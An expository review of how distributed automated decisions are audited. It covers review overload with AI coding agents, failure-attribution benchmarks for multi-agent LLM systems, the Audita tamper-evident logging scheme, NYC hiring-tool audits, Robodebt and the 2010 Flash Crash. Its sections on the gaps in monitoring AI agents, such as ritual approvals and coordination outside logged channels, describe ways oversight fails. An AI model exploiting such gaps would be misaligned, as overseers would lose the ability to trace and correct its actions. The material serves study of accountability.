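Pairwise tests can miss problems that arise only from a combination of three settings. Suppose the lender also sends applicants to a human reviewer if they miss the credit cutoff by less than some margin. With a margin of two percentage points, a person reviews the courier's 9% and may approve the loan. An automatic refusal now requires a high document cutoff, a low credit cutoff and a narrow margin, and a set of pairwise tests may not include that combination. The auditor also has to know that all 12 thresholds exist and be able to change them, including any that belong to a vendor.

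An auditor can avoid checking combinations of settings by looking only at final decisions. The lender uses one combination at a time, so the auditor can compare approval rates in last quarter's applications. Or the auditor can submit pairs of test applications that differ only in the sharpness of the photograph. Either method takes about the same work whether the lender has 12 thresholds or 1,200.

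But such an audit covers only the current settings, and it doesn't identify which threshold to change. It also finds only the differences that the auditor thinks to look for, and some of these may be missing from the lender's data. For example, the database doesn't record which applicants have bad phone cameras. The lender also doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it is hard to tell from the decisions alone how many refusals were mistakes.

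### Changes after the audit

The lender's credit team retrains its model every quarter, so an audit in January covers a model that the team will replace in April. If an engineer lowers a cutoff from 8% to 7%, the lender can log the change and order a new audit. But retraining can change who gets a loan even when every cutoff stays the same, and the change log may show only that a scheduled job ran.

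One response is to monitor the system between audits. Solozobov describes monitors that track shifts in the data, the scores and the rate at which people override the system, before anyone knows which decisions were right. These can detect a stale data feed, but they may miss errors that leave the overall distributions unchanged.

A monitor that compares each quarter only with the one before can also miss a slow feedback loop. If the gap in approval rates between two groups grows by one percentage point a quarter, no single change looks alarming, but after three years the gap has grown by 12 points. To detect this, the lender would also have to compare each new model with a fixed baseline.

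### The accountability horizon

Many of the rules an auditor needs to examine belong to other companies. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how firms build products from services that other firms continue to run and control. Even a home thermostat may depend on a national weather service that takes readings from other people's thermometers.

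A company usually knows the firms it deals with, and perhaps the firms they deal with. Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which it cannot see. This limited view makes risks hard to assess in advance, because an assessor has to know both how a system was made and how it will be used. The lender's document vendor knows how it trained its model but may not know that the "unverified" mark feeds a fraud score, while the lender knows about the fraud score but can't inspect the training. Often nobody knows enough about both to assess the risks reliably. Cobbe and colleagues say that risk management is arguably the wrong approach for such supply chains, although laws such as the EU's AI Act rely on it.

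The chain of services can also differ from one case to the next. If one service detects a face in a video, the system may call a second to identify the person, and depending on the answer, a third may raise an alert. A complete list of the companies involved may therefore be available only after the outcome. Providers also update their models regularly, and customers may not notice the changes or may be unable to reassess the updated models. If a company doesn't know who will later demand an explanation, it also doesn't know which records to keep.

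Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data as it moves between companies, and having AI providers check who their customers are and what they intend to do, as banks do. Customer checks may let providers see only one or two companies further along the chain. EU data protection law gives people a right to know who has received their personal data, but a company that doesn't know the recipients can name only the categories they fall into.

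The paper's argument is conceptual, and it doesn't measure how much of a chain companies can actually see. The paper also notes that auditing is easier because the relationship between two particular companies often lasts even when the route data takes keeps changing, and because a few large cloud providers appear in many chains. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss new work, calls these providers tempting targets for regulation but warns that they have the resources to influence the rules.

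### Approvals without understanding

An organisation might try to make someone answerable by requiring a person to approve every decision. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that this stops working when approvals are needed faster than people can understand what they are approving. A *responsibility vacuum* occurs when no one has both the authority to approve a decision and the capacity to understand it. Their main case is software development, where AI agents change a program, automated checks test the changes and a person approves them.

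Romanchuk and Bondar compare G, the rate at which decisions that need approval arrive, with H, the rate at which a reviewer can properly understand them. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day and needs 20 minutes for each change, so H is 18 changes a day. If 15 changes arrive each day, the reviewer can read them all. If 180 arrive, the reviewer has two minutes for each and will probably look for the green ticks that mark successful automated checks. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that beyond some ratio of G to H, review becomes a ritual that no longer affects what gets approved. An auditor can't see this in the records, because a careful approval and a ritual one produce the same entry.

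The usual remedy is to add more automated checks, but this may make auditing harder. A check result is quicker to read than the code, so a reviewer with a fixed amount of time reads more results and less code. Over time, reviewers may get used to this and become less familiar with the code. The checks still catch the errors they were written to catch, but passing them doesn't show that they test for the right things.

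The part about overload follows fairly directly from its assumptions, which are that people approve decisions one by one, managers favour speed, and nobody owns a whole batch of decisions. A company can avoid the vacuum by limiting the number of changes or by making somebody answerable for each batch, which Romanchuk and Bondar recommend. The claim about automated checks is less secure, because a reviewer who no longer has to run tests by hand has more time to read the code, which would raise H. Measurements would be needed to show which effect is larger. The paper has none, and Romanchuk and Bondar maintain that their argument doesn't need any.

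*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,596 changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and propose changes to it. 61% of the changes had no recorded review, and 59% of those with a review were reviewed only by AI tools. However, in projects that had both agent-written and human-written changes, 29% of the agents' changes had no review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. Based on the paper's counts, a person reviewed about 30% of the changes in each group. About a quarter of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

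The trend is also disputed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of accepted agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written changes. A growing vacuum would be expected to raise that share. But projects accepted agents' changes several times faster and with less discussion. For 40.1% of agents' changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, while the comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. The paper also cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

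*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code, which suggests that they do not simply approve AI-generated code without scrutiny.

These figures warrant caution because the studies' results differ widely even for ordinary human-written code. Agarwal and colleagues found no human review for about 14% of accepted changes, while the counts by Duma and colleagues imply about 69% for all the human-written changes in their sample. The results evidently depend heavily on samples and definitions. More importantly, none of the studies measured whether reviewers understood what they approved. A developer may read code carefully and leave no comment, or write "looks good" without reading any of it. A better test would plant errors in the code and measure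 whether reviewers catch fewer of them as the workload and the number of green ticks increase.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit of each tool every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for the results and found 44 reports covering 116 audits up to early November 2024.

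The main calculation is an *impact ratio*. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but doesn't require any particular result.

When a tool gives each candidate a score instead of a yes or no, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the sample median, whatever cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio, which here is the women's rate divided by the men's, is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200 candidates, and they include 130 men and 70 women, the same ratio calculated from interview rates is 0.54.

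Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. When there isn't enough real data, the law permits test data, and in some cases auditors used software to generate candidates' scores at random. Most audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all of these applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

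The law's biggest weakness for a distributed decision is that it applies to each tool separately. Suppose a CV screener passes women at 85% of the rate for men, and a video interview tool then does the same among the remaining candidates. Each tool has an impact ratio of 0.85, which is above the usual threshold of 0.8, but the combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. An auditor would have to follow candidates through both stages to notice this.

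A system of many small rules may even fall outside a law that requires audits. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), New York City's law covers a tool if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that combines four tools with equal weight could argue that none of them qualifies, unless the city treated the combination as one tool. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, but a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because employers have so much freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. Wright and colleagues, who found only 13 distinct audit reports in an earlier study, call this "null compliance".

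The latest official review of enforcement is a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, covering the law's first two years. The Comptroller called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's summary. The department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations. In August, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still listed the Comptroller's findings among the main developments in the regulation of AI at work.

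Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division, and is paying attention to algorithmic decisions. Stricter enforcement could produce more audits and correct some of the faulty ones. It wouldn't change the use of the median, the pooling of employers' data or the separate treatment of each tool, because the law allows or requires all three.

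### When many rules are easier to inspect

A single large model isn't necessarily easier to audit. Suppose the lender replaced its four steps with one neural network that takes in the payslip photograph, income and payment history and returns a yes or no. The auditor would have one object to examine, one log and one owner. But there would be no document cutoff of 0.90 to question, and a blurred photograph could lower an applicant's chances without leaving an "unverified" mark. With the four-rule system, an auditor with access can find the mark, rerun the application without it and see that the courier would have been approved.

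Solozobov's ratings support this point. Each type of system is scored by how many of the six kinds of evidence it produces without extra recording tools. Systems of fixed rules score five, models combined with written rules score three, models with a human reviewer score one and groups of AI agents score zero. Models combined with rules score higher than models with a human reviewer, even though they usually involve more automation, because written rules have explicit thresholds and record why they sent a case to a person, while a human reviewer may not. These scores are one author's judgements about types of system, not measurements of real ones. If evidence that needs extra tools gets half credit, the order stays the same, but a model with a human reviewer rises from 17% of the maximum to 58%.

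Readable rules don't reduce the number of combinations, but an auditor can replay any suspicious case if someone has kept every version of every rule and used the same case number in every log. The lender could order its own teams to keep these records immediately, but it would need a contract that gives it access to the document vendor's model.

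## After a failure, can anyone tell which part caused it?

*Failure attribution* is the task of identifying which component or agent caused a system's failure, and at which step. An investigator who has every version of the lender's rules can do part of this by rerunning the courier's application and changing one thing at a time. The reruns show that changing the blurred photograph, the document cutoff or the credit cutoff alone would have changed the outcome, but not which of the three to call the cause.

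The lender is an easy case because its rules give the same answer every time and each step records a number. AI agents, by contrast, send one another long messages in ordinary language and may act differently when run again. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that older methods of locating software faults assume that components behave largely predictably. An investigator may have only a log of what each agent wrote, so researchers have tested whether a language model can read the log and find the mistake.

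### Finding the agent and the step

The Who&When benchmark (2025) consists of 184 logs of tasks that groups of agents failed. Experts labelled each log with the responsible agent and the *decisive step*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces a failure in one log, where agents have to count the films that two rankings share. At step 12, an agent retrieves a correct table from the web. The decisive error comes at step 16, when another agent misreads the table, leaving the tenth film out of the top ten and putting the eleventh in. The wrong answer appears at step 19, when the agents report five shared films instead of six.

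The best early methods identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of the logs and the responsible step in 14.2%, according to Du and Chen's *Audita* (2026). In October 2026 Deng and colleagues reported 72.3% for agents and 52.7% for steps, ahead of seven other methods they ran on the same logs. In their method, DeFA, a language model maps which earlier messages each step used. It then picks out suspicious steps, traces whether later steps repeated or corrected their errors, and judges which step was decisive. When the researchers withheld the traced links from the final judgement, step accuracy fell to 40.2%.

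Long logs remain difficult, and DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps. Its answer was within three steps of the labelled one in 71.7% of all the logs, so a developer can often use it to decide where to start reading. Cost is less of an obstacle, as *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) analysed 1,228 failed runs for an estimated $1.90 in total. Its method checks whether each agent faithfully used what it received from the others.

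### Planted errors

Experts can mislabel a log, so a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, creates its failures deliberately. It replays successful runs exactly up to a chosen point and plants an error there, which produced 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark includes a run only if the planted error turned success into failure, which confirms that the error made the difference.

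Deng and colleagues tested the language model GLM-5.2 on both benchmarks. They used 300 text-only runs from the newer benchmark, 89 of which counted towards the score for agents.

| Method | Agent, natural failures | Step, natural failures | Agent, planted errors | Step, planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once about the whole log | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

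When the model was simply asked about the whole log, it found 17.9% of the decisive steps in natural failures and 69.7% of the planted ones. The 80.3% is therefore mostly a sign that planted errors are easier to find, and is weak evidence of how DeFA would do on a company's own failures. Guo and colleagues have evidence of why planted errors are easier to find. In one group of runs with planted errors, a step that their method flagged as a misuse of information was the decisive one 59.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% in natural failures, perhaps because a run that fails by itself often contains several mistakes.

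The planting can also leave traces. Guo and colleagues found that a progress record in the raw files revealed the planted step in 636 of 811 runs from one system. They deleted such records before testing. A score from a test that included them would be hard to interpret.

Training can matter more than model size for identifying which agent caused a failure. In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for this kind of task and improved the software around it. The small model beat the much larger Qwen3.8-Max by 4.4 percentage points at naming the responsible agent in runs with planted errors.

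### Is there one right answer?

All of these scores depend on the assumption that each failure has a correct label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) challenged this assumption. In 289 logs, three experienced annotators independently marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three annotators marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%.

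Some of these differences are reasonable. One expert may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another is content for them to start by writing code, so the two will place the first mistake at different steps. In and colleagues propose ranking steps by how many experts blame them, and scoring a model on how well it reproduces that ranking. On this test, with hand-designed groups of agents, the best single model scored 0.44 out of 1 and a random ranking scored 0.13. They conclude that earlier scores were low because the tests insisted on one label, not because the models were weak.

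That conclusion seems too strong, because the annotators could mark as many steps as they liked and one of them may have been stricter than the others. Chen and colleagues asked their annotators for one agent and one step per failure, and gave them much fuller records. Before any discussion, these annotators' agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts can agree fairly well if told exactly what to look for, though models still did badly at finding the steps they agreed on.

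The instructions matter because "decisive" can mean different things. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent lets it through. The decisive step is the invention under the Who&When definition. Chen and colleagues choose the failed check, because the system could have recovered until then. At the lender, the first definition might point to the vendor's document model and the second to whoever should have caught its mistakes. Reading the logs can't settle which definition to use, because that depends on whose job it was to prevent the failure.

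TraceElephant, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in April 2026, contains 220 failures from three systems, including one that writes software. Who&When mostly records what agents wrote, but TraceElephant also records the instructions and messages each agent received, and investigators can rerun the systems. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When logs, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause of the failure from the agents' outputs alone.

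| What the investigating model could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and reruns | 67% | 33% |

In these tests the model was also given the correct answer to the failed task. Without that answer, accuracy with reruns fell to 61% for identifying the responsible agent and 28% for identifying the decisive step. Early mistakes were especially hard to find. In one system, the model working from the full record located 52% of the decisive steps that came late in a run but only 8% of those that came early. Reruns added little, but the method used them only to check a few candidates it had already picked from the record.

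Some failures have a cause other than an agent, and a label that has to name an agent can't record that cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 45% of the failures of hand-designed systems in Who&When, the model provider's content filter crashed the run, and the surrounding software then gave a final answer that no agent had written.

A high score can also come from guessing. If the decisive step is step 2 in 30% of a set of logs, a program that always answers "step 2" scores 30% without reading the logs. For this reason, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports only how far a method improves on a guess based on position.

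### Degrees of causal responsibility

An alternative to a single label is to grade everyone's causal responsibility. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a formula for this in 2004:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on what a party did. If no set of changes would do this, the party's degree is 0.

Suppose a committee of 11 decides by majority. After a 6–5 vote, any member of the majority could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each one's degree of responsibility is 1. After an 11–0 vote, five other members would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the result, so k is 5 and each member's degree is 1/6.

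| Vote | Other votes that must change first (k) | Degree of each majority voter |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |

These degrees add up to 6 after the close vote and to 11/6 after the unanimous one, not to 1, so a court couldn't simply use them as shares when dividing the compensation.

The formula gives a sensible answer where the but-for test fails. If the lender runs both checks on every application, then for the earlier applicant who failed both the fraud and credit cutoffs, each cutoff becomes decisive once the other team relaxes its own. So k is 1, and each cutoff has a degree of 1/2. In the courier's case, the document and credit cutoffs each have a degree of 1, because relaxing either would have been enough to change the outcome.

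The formula can also cover omissions. Suppose the lender's procedures require someone to phone any applicant whose documents come back "unverified", and nobody phoned the courier. If a call would have produced a better photograph and a loan, the missing call has a degree of 1. To apply the formula to omissions sensibly, an investigator needs a list of duties, because otherwise everyone who didn't phone the courier would count as a cause.

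Omissions seem to be common in groups of agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a close reading of 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the log showed evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the Who&When logs, an agent with a checking or supervising role stayed silent during the decisive error, and the label attributed the error to another agent.

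The formula counts changes but doesn't account for how likely or reasonable they are. It also gives people in a large majority very little responsibility. After a 1,001–0 vote, each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/501, although each did the same thing as a voter in the 6–5 case. The degree measures how close a party came to deciding the outcome, not how much blame the party deserves.

### Audita

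Grading causes is of little use if the parties don't trust the log. Even where the law requires a company to keep one, an ordinary log doesn't prove who wrote an entry or that nothing is missing. Du and Chen designed Audita, a five-part system described in their August 2026 paper, to deal with both problems. Their main example is a fleet of robots controlled by AI agents.

1. *Signed messages.* Every agent, machine and human supervisor signs each message with a secret digital key. The message also lists the earlier messages that prompted it and the effect that its author intends.
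2. *A tamper-evident record.* At regular intervals, the system computes a short digital fingerprint of all the new messages and links it to the previous fingerprint. The machine's maker, the factory, the insurer and the regulator all hold the fingerprints, so they would notice if anyone changed an old message.
3. *A check on effects.* After an accident, Audita gathers the messages that led up to it and drops any command that never took effect.
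4. *Graded causation.* It gives the authors of the remaining commands a degree of responsibility, and does the same for anyone who failed to take a required action.
5. *Replay.* It reruns the events without each supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set margin.

The check on effects matters when one event prevents another. Suppose the fraud team's refusal closes an application before the credit model runs. Under Audita, the credit team would not count as a cause of that refusal, even though its cutoff would also have led to one.

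Audita reports causation separately from fault. It compares each party's conduct with a list of duties that the operator registers in advance, and finds a party culpable only if it broke a duty and was also a cause. A robot that faithfully carried out a bad instruction may be a cause without being at fault, while a supervisor who skipped an inspection is at fault but did not cause the failure if the inspection would have found nothing. Du and Chen intend the result as evidence for courts and insurers, not as a ruling on who should pay.

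Audita has several proven guarantees, which hold under assumptions about replay, recording and keys. Entries that fail verification can't change the verdict. Missing entries make it less precise, so Audita reports a range of possible degrees and identifies the parties whose entries are missing. In 450 tests with deleted messages, the range always contained the true value. A party whose own recorded conduct complied with its duties is never found culpable, though it may still appear as a cause.

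Du and Chen also prove that no test of recorded conduct can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm, because careful parties sometimes make honest mistakes.

### How well it works

Du and Chen first tested Audita on agents solving school mathematics problems. Three agents each attempted a problem, another combined their answers, and others planned and checked the work. They introduced faults and added up the differences between the degrees each method reported and the true degrees. The average error was 0.589 for a language model reading the log and 0.159 for Audita, which did not see the correct answers. A version of Audita that ignored duties had an average error of 0.408, so much of the improvement came from knowing in advance what each agent was supposed to do.

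In 138 of the 145 failures, the correct answer was two causes, the agent that made the mistake and the agent that combined the answers. This is partly because the researchers gave the combining agent a duty that would have prevented most failures. When they changed the list of duties but not the causal facts, the findings of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases, so whoever writes that list has a lot of influence over who is found at fault.

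The second test used over 1,000 simulated robot incidents, with causal patterns taken from 42 public accident records. Audita made no errors, but the researchers had worked out the true answers using exact reruns and the same theory of causation that Audita applies. The result shows that the software applies the theory correctly, but it doesn't establish that the theory is the right account of responsibility.

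The results for accidents with no culprit are more worrying for anyone who relies on log-reading models. Du and Chen simulated 300 such accidents and gave the models the option to answer "none". The models named a culprit every time, while Audita never did.

Audita's advantage disappears on logs from systems that nobody can rerun. On the Who&When logs, a reduced version of Audita identified the agent that caused the failure in 40.8% of cases, while the same language model reading the logs in the ordinary way identified it in 41% to 51%. To get the advantage, a company would have to install Audita's signing and replay machinery before the failure.

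Large incidents are also a problem, because the computing time doubles with each additional possible cause. Audita can handle about eight possible causes in a second, but the lender's 12 thresholds would take about 16 seconds, and 30 possible causes would take around seven weeks.

### Influence that leaves no message

The guarantees assume that investigators can replay events exactly. This requires a company to keep the same version of every model and run requests one at a time, since processing them in batches can change how the computer rounds numbers. A company that rents a model over the internet may not control either. It can still repeat the events many times and estimate how much a suspected cause raised the risk of failure, but the result is a probability. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for a reporting standard based on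 actual reruns, which would rule out relying on a model's account of what might have happened.

Another assumption is that nobody steals a signing key. A signature shows which key someone used, and identifies the author only if nobody but the key's owner has it.

The hardest assumption to meet is that parties influence one another only through recorded messages. In a shared environment, one party can affect another without sending it anything. A robot leaves a crate in an aisle, and a second robot swerves around it and hits a shelf. Audita could record every command to both robots perfectly, and the record would still show no link between them. Software has the same problem when one agent edits a shared file and another reads it the next day. In the lender's feedback loop, the collections vendor also influences the credit model without sending the credit team a message.

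Du and Chen measured what happens when this assumption fails by moving 31% of the coordination between parties outside the recorded channel. Audita could no longer detect 15.7% of the responsibility, but in 1,200 simulated cases the missing records never led it to assign anyone too much. Its accusations were therefore still sound, but when it cleared a party, that finding held only for the evidence in the record. A company could reduce the problem by recording every time an agent reads or changes a shared file. Those records wouldn't capture coordination that arises because several lenders' models respond at once to a fall in house prices or a rise in unemployment.

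Audita also needs a harm that happens at a particular moment, such as a collision or a ruined batch of goods. Du and Chen exclude harms that build up without such a moment, which would rule out a widening gap in approval rates between applicants with little credit history and those with a long one. The lender could declare an incident on the day the gap passes five percentage points, but the possible causes would then include thousands of loan decisions and every retraining of the credit model since the gap began to grow. Du and Chen also haven't yet tested the system on physical robots or in a working business.

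## What have investigations of real failures found?

Researchers have tested failure attribution methods mostly on benchmark logs and simulated accidents. Official investigators of real failures have worked from memos, witnesses and trading records, and have asked broader questions. Three failures left unusually full public records: Australia's Robodebt scheme, the US "Flash Crash" of 2010, and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. The useful questions about each are which local rules operated, how they interacted, who knew about the failure or could have stopped it, and who bore the consequences. Failures investigated less thoroughly may look different.

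### Robodebt

"Robodebt" is the popular name for an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. According to Mortgage Business, it ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

1. The tax office supplied the yearly income that employers had reported for each person.
2. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared this figure with the income the person had declared while claiming. A discrepancy triggered a letter asking for an explanation.
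3. If the person didn't reply or couldn't produce payslips, the department spread the income evenly over the period of employment in the tax record. This was often the whole year, even for people who had worked for only part of it.
4. The department recalculated the benefit for every fortnight and demanded the difference. It passed some of the debts to private collectors.

The third step is called *income averaging*. It causes errors because a person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, not over the year. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. A warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. The worker then loses the job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights, and correctly receives A$600 in each of them.

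The worker earns A$26,000 a year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income the benefit would be only A$200, so the department concludes that it overpaid A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights and demands A$5,200, when in fact it overpaid nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns a steady A$1,000 a fortnight, so anyone who tested the rule only on people with regular wages would have found nothing wrong.

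Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the later inquiry, explained in The Conversation that few people on benefits had such regular wages. Students were especially badly placed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He found averaging completely inconsistent with the social security policies governments had developed since the 1980s.

Averaging did more harm when combined with the reply deadline. Staff had usually investigated discrepancies themselves, for instance by asking the employer for pay records. Now the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. A letter sent to an old address could lead to a debt because the department treated silence as confirming the average. The tax office's figure was correct for tax purposes and the department's arithmetic was sound, but the department wrongly treated a yearly total as evidence of what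 someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

Lawyers checked Robodebt's averaging rule and it failed, so Robodebt is not really a case in which every part passed its check. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the Department of Human Services set out the scheme in June 2014 without identifying the law as an obstacle. The separate Department of Social Services asked for legal advice and heard in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". There is no evidence that it passed this advice on to Human Services at the time.

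A briefing to ministers in early 2015 also noted that the law might have to change, but the proposal that reached cabinet indicated that no change was needed. Once the scheme was running, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge their debts, repeatedly ruled against income averaging. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, neither these rulings nor several inquiries by oversight agencies stopped the scheme. The department could accept a ruling, cancel that person's debt and continue averaging other people's incomes.

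The government stopped using averaging in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised. This chronology comes from a summary of the inquiry's findings by Australia's banking and insurance regulator (APRA, 2024).

That inquiry was the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces passages in which she called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its lack of a legal basis. She also found that Morrison, social services minister when the scheme began, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he had not asked why the advice about legislation had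 changed. Morrison rejected the finding.

Investigators needed exceptional powers to establish all this. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents and 115 witnesses appeared, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Ordinary recipients had only a letter and a phone number to find out where a debt came from.

The people who received the debts bore most of the consequences. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The government agreed in the 2020 settlement to pay A$112 million, less than A$280 for each person affected before legal costs, in addition to cancelling or refunding the debts. It agreed to pay a further A$475 million in September 2025, after the victims' lawyers challenged that settlement using evidence from the Commission.

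Consequences for officials have been smaller and slower to arrive. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants, including two former heads of department, had breached the service's code of conduct 97 times between them. It could fine or demote those who still worked for the government but could not punish those who had left. Holmes put recommendations for civil and criminal action against individuals in a sealed chapter. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people she had referred. It reversed that decision in February 2025, after its inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest.

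Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations address the gaps between the parts of the system. The commission asked the government to get end-to-end legal advice on its data exchanges with the tax office, to publish the business rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and to consider giving a body the power to audit such decisions. It also asked for a way to publish significant tribunal rulings on social security, so that people could learn when the government had lost a case like theirs.

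### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that about 250 firms traded the E-Mini, the most important product involved, between 2 and 3 pm. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

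In September 2010, the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the May 6 flash crash. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the report's executive summary. The staffs' account begins with a mutual fund company that set out to protect itself against a fall in share prices by using an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about US$4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sent orders at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

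Tying sales to volume was risky in this market, because volume could rise without the plentiful buyers that heavy trading usually indicates. Many of the other firms were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They bought some of the fund's contracts, reached their own limits and began to sell, largely to one another. The same contracts passed quickly from firm to firm, and each trade added to the volume.

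In a hypothetical example, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in the last minute, the rule sells 900 in the next. If the high-frequency traders then pass contracts around until volume reaches 50,000, the rule sells 4,500, even though no new long-term buyer has appeared. The extra sales give the traders more contracts to pass around, which creates a feedback loop between rules that belong to different firms. The fund's rule had no price limit that could break this loop.

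According to the joint report, high-frequency traders accounted for about 49% of the volume in one 14-second period, trading over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The fund company took about 20 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. On an earlier occasion, it had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a large order, using a mixture of people and algorithms that took account of price and time.

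The trouble spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems had a rule to stop trading when prices moved abnormally, so that a person could check the data for errors. The rule was sensible for each firm, but many firms stopped at once and buyers withdrew. Market makers, firms that had to display a price at all times, did so with placeholder offers to buy at prices as low as one cent, which they never expected anyone to accept. Customers' orders to sell at the best available price were then matched with those offers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their levels minutes earlier.

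Another automatic rule ended the fall in the E-Mini. At 2:45:28 pm the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused trading for five seconds because the next orders would have moved the price too far. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover, though the fund's algorithm was still selling.

The fund company could have set a price limit, and any trading firm could have changed its own program, but none of them could see or change all the rules involved. Oversight was also divided, since the SEC regulated shares and the CFTC regulated futures. The closest thing to a market-wide control was a rule that halted all share trading after a large fall in the Dow. It wasn't triggered, because after 2:30 pm it required a fall of at least 20%, and the Dow was down a little over 9% at its lowest, at about 2:47 pm. Afterwards, the exchanges cancelled only the trades at least 60%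 away from earlier prices, so anyone who had sold at half price had to accept the loss.

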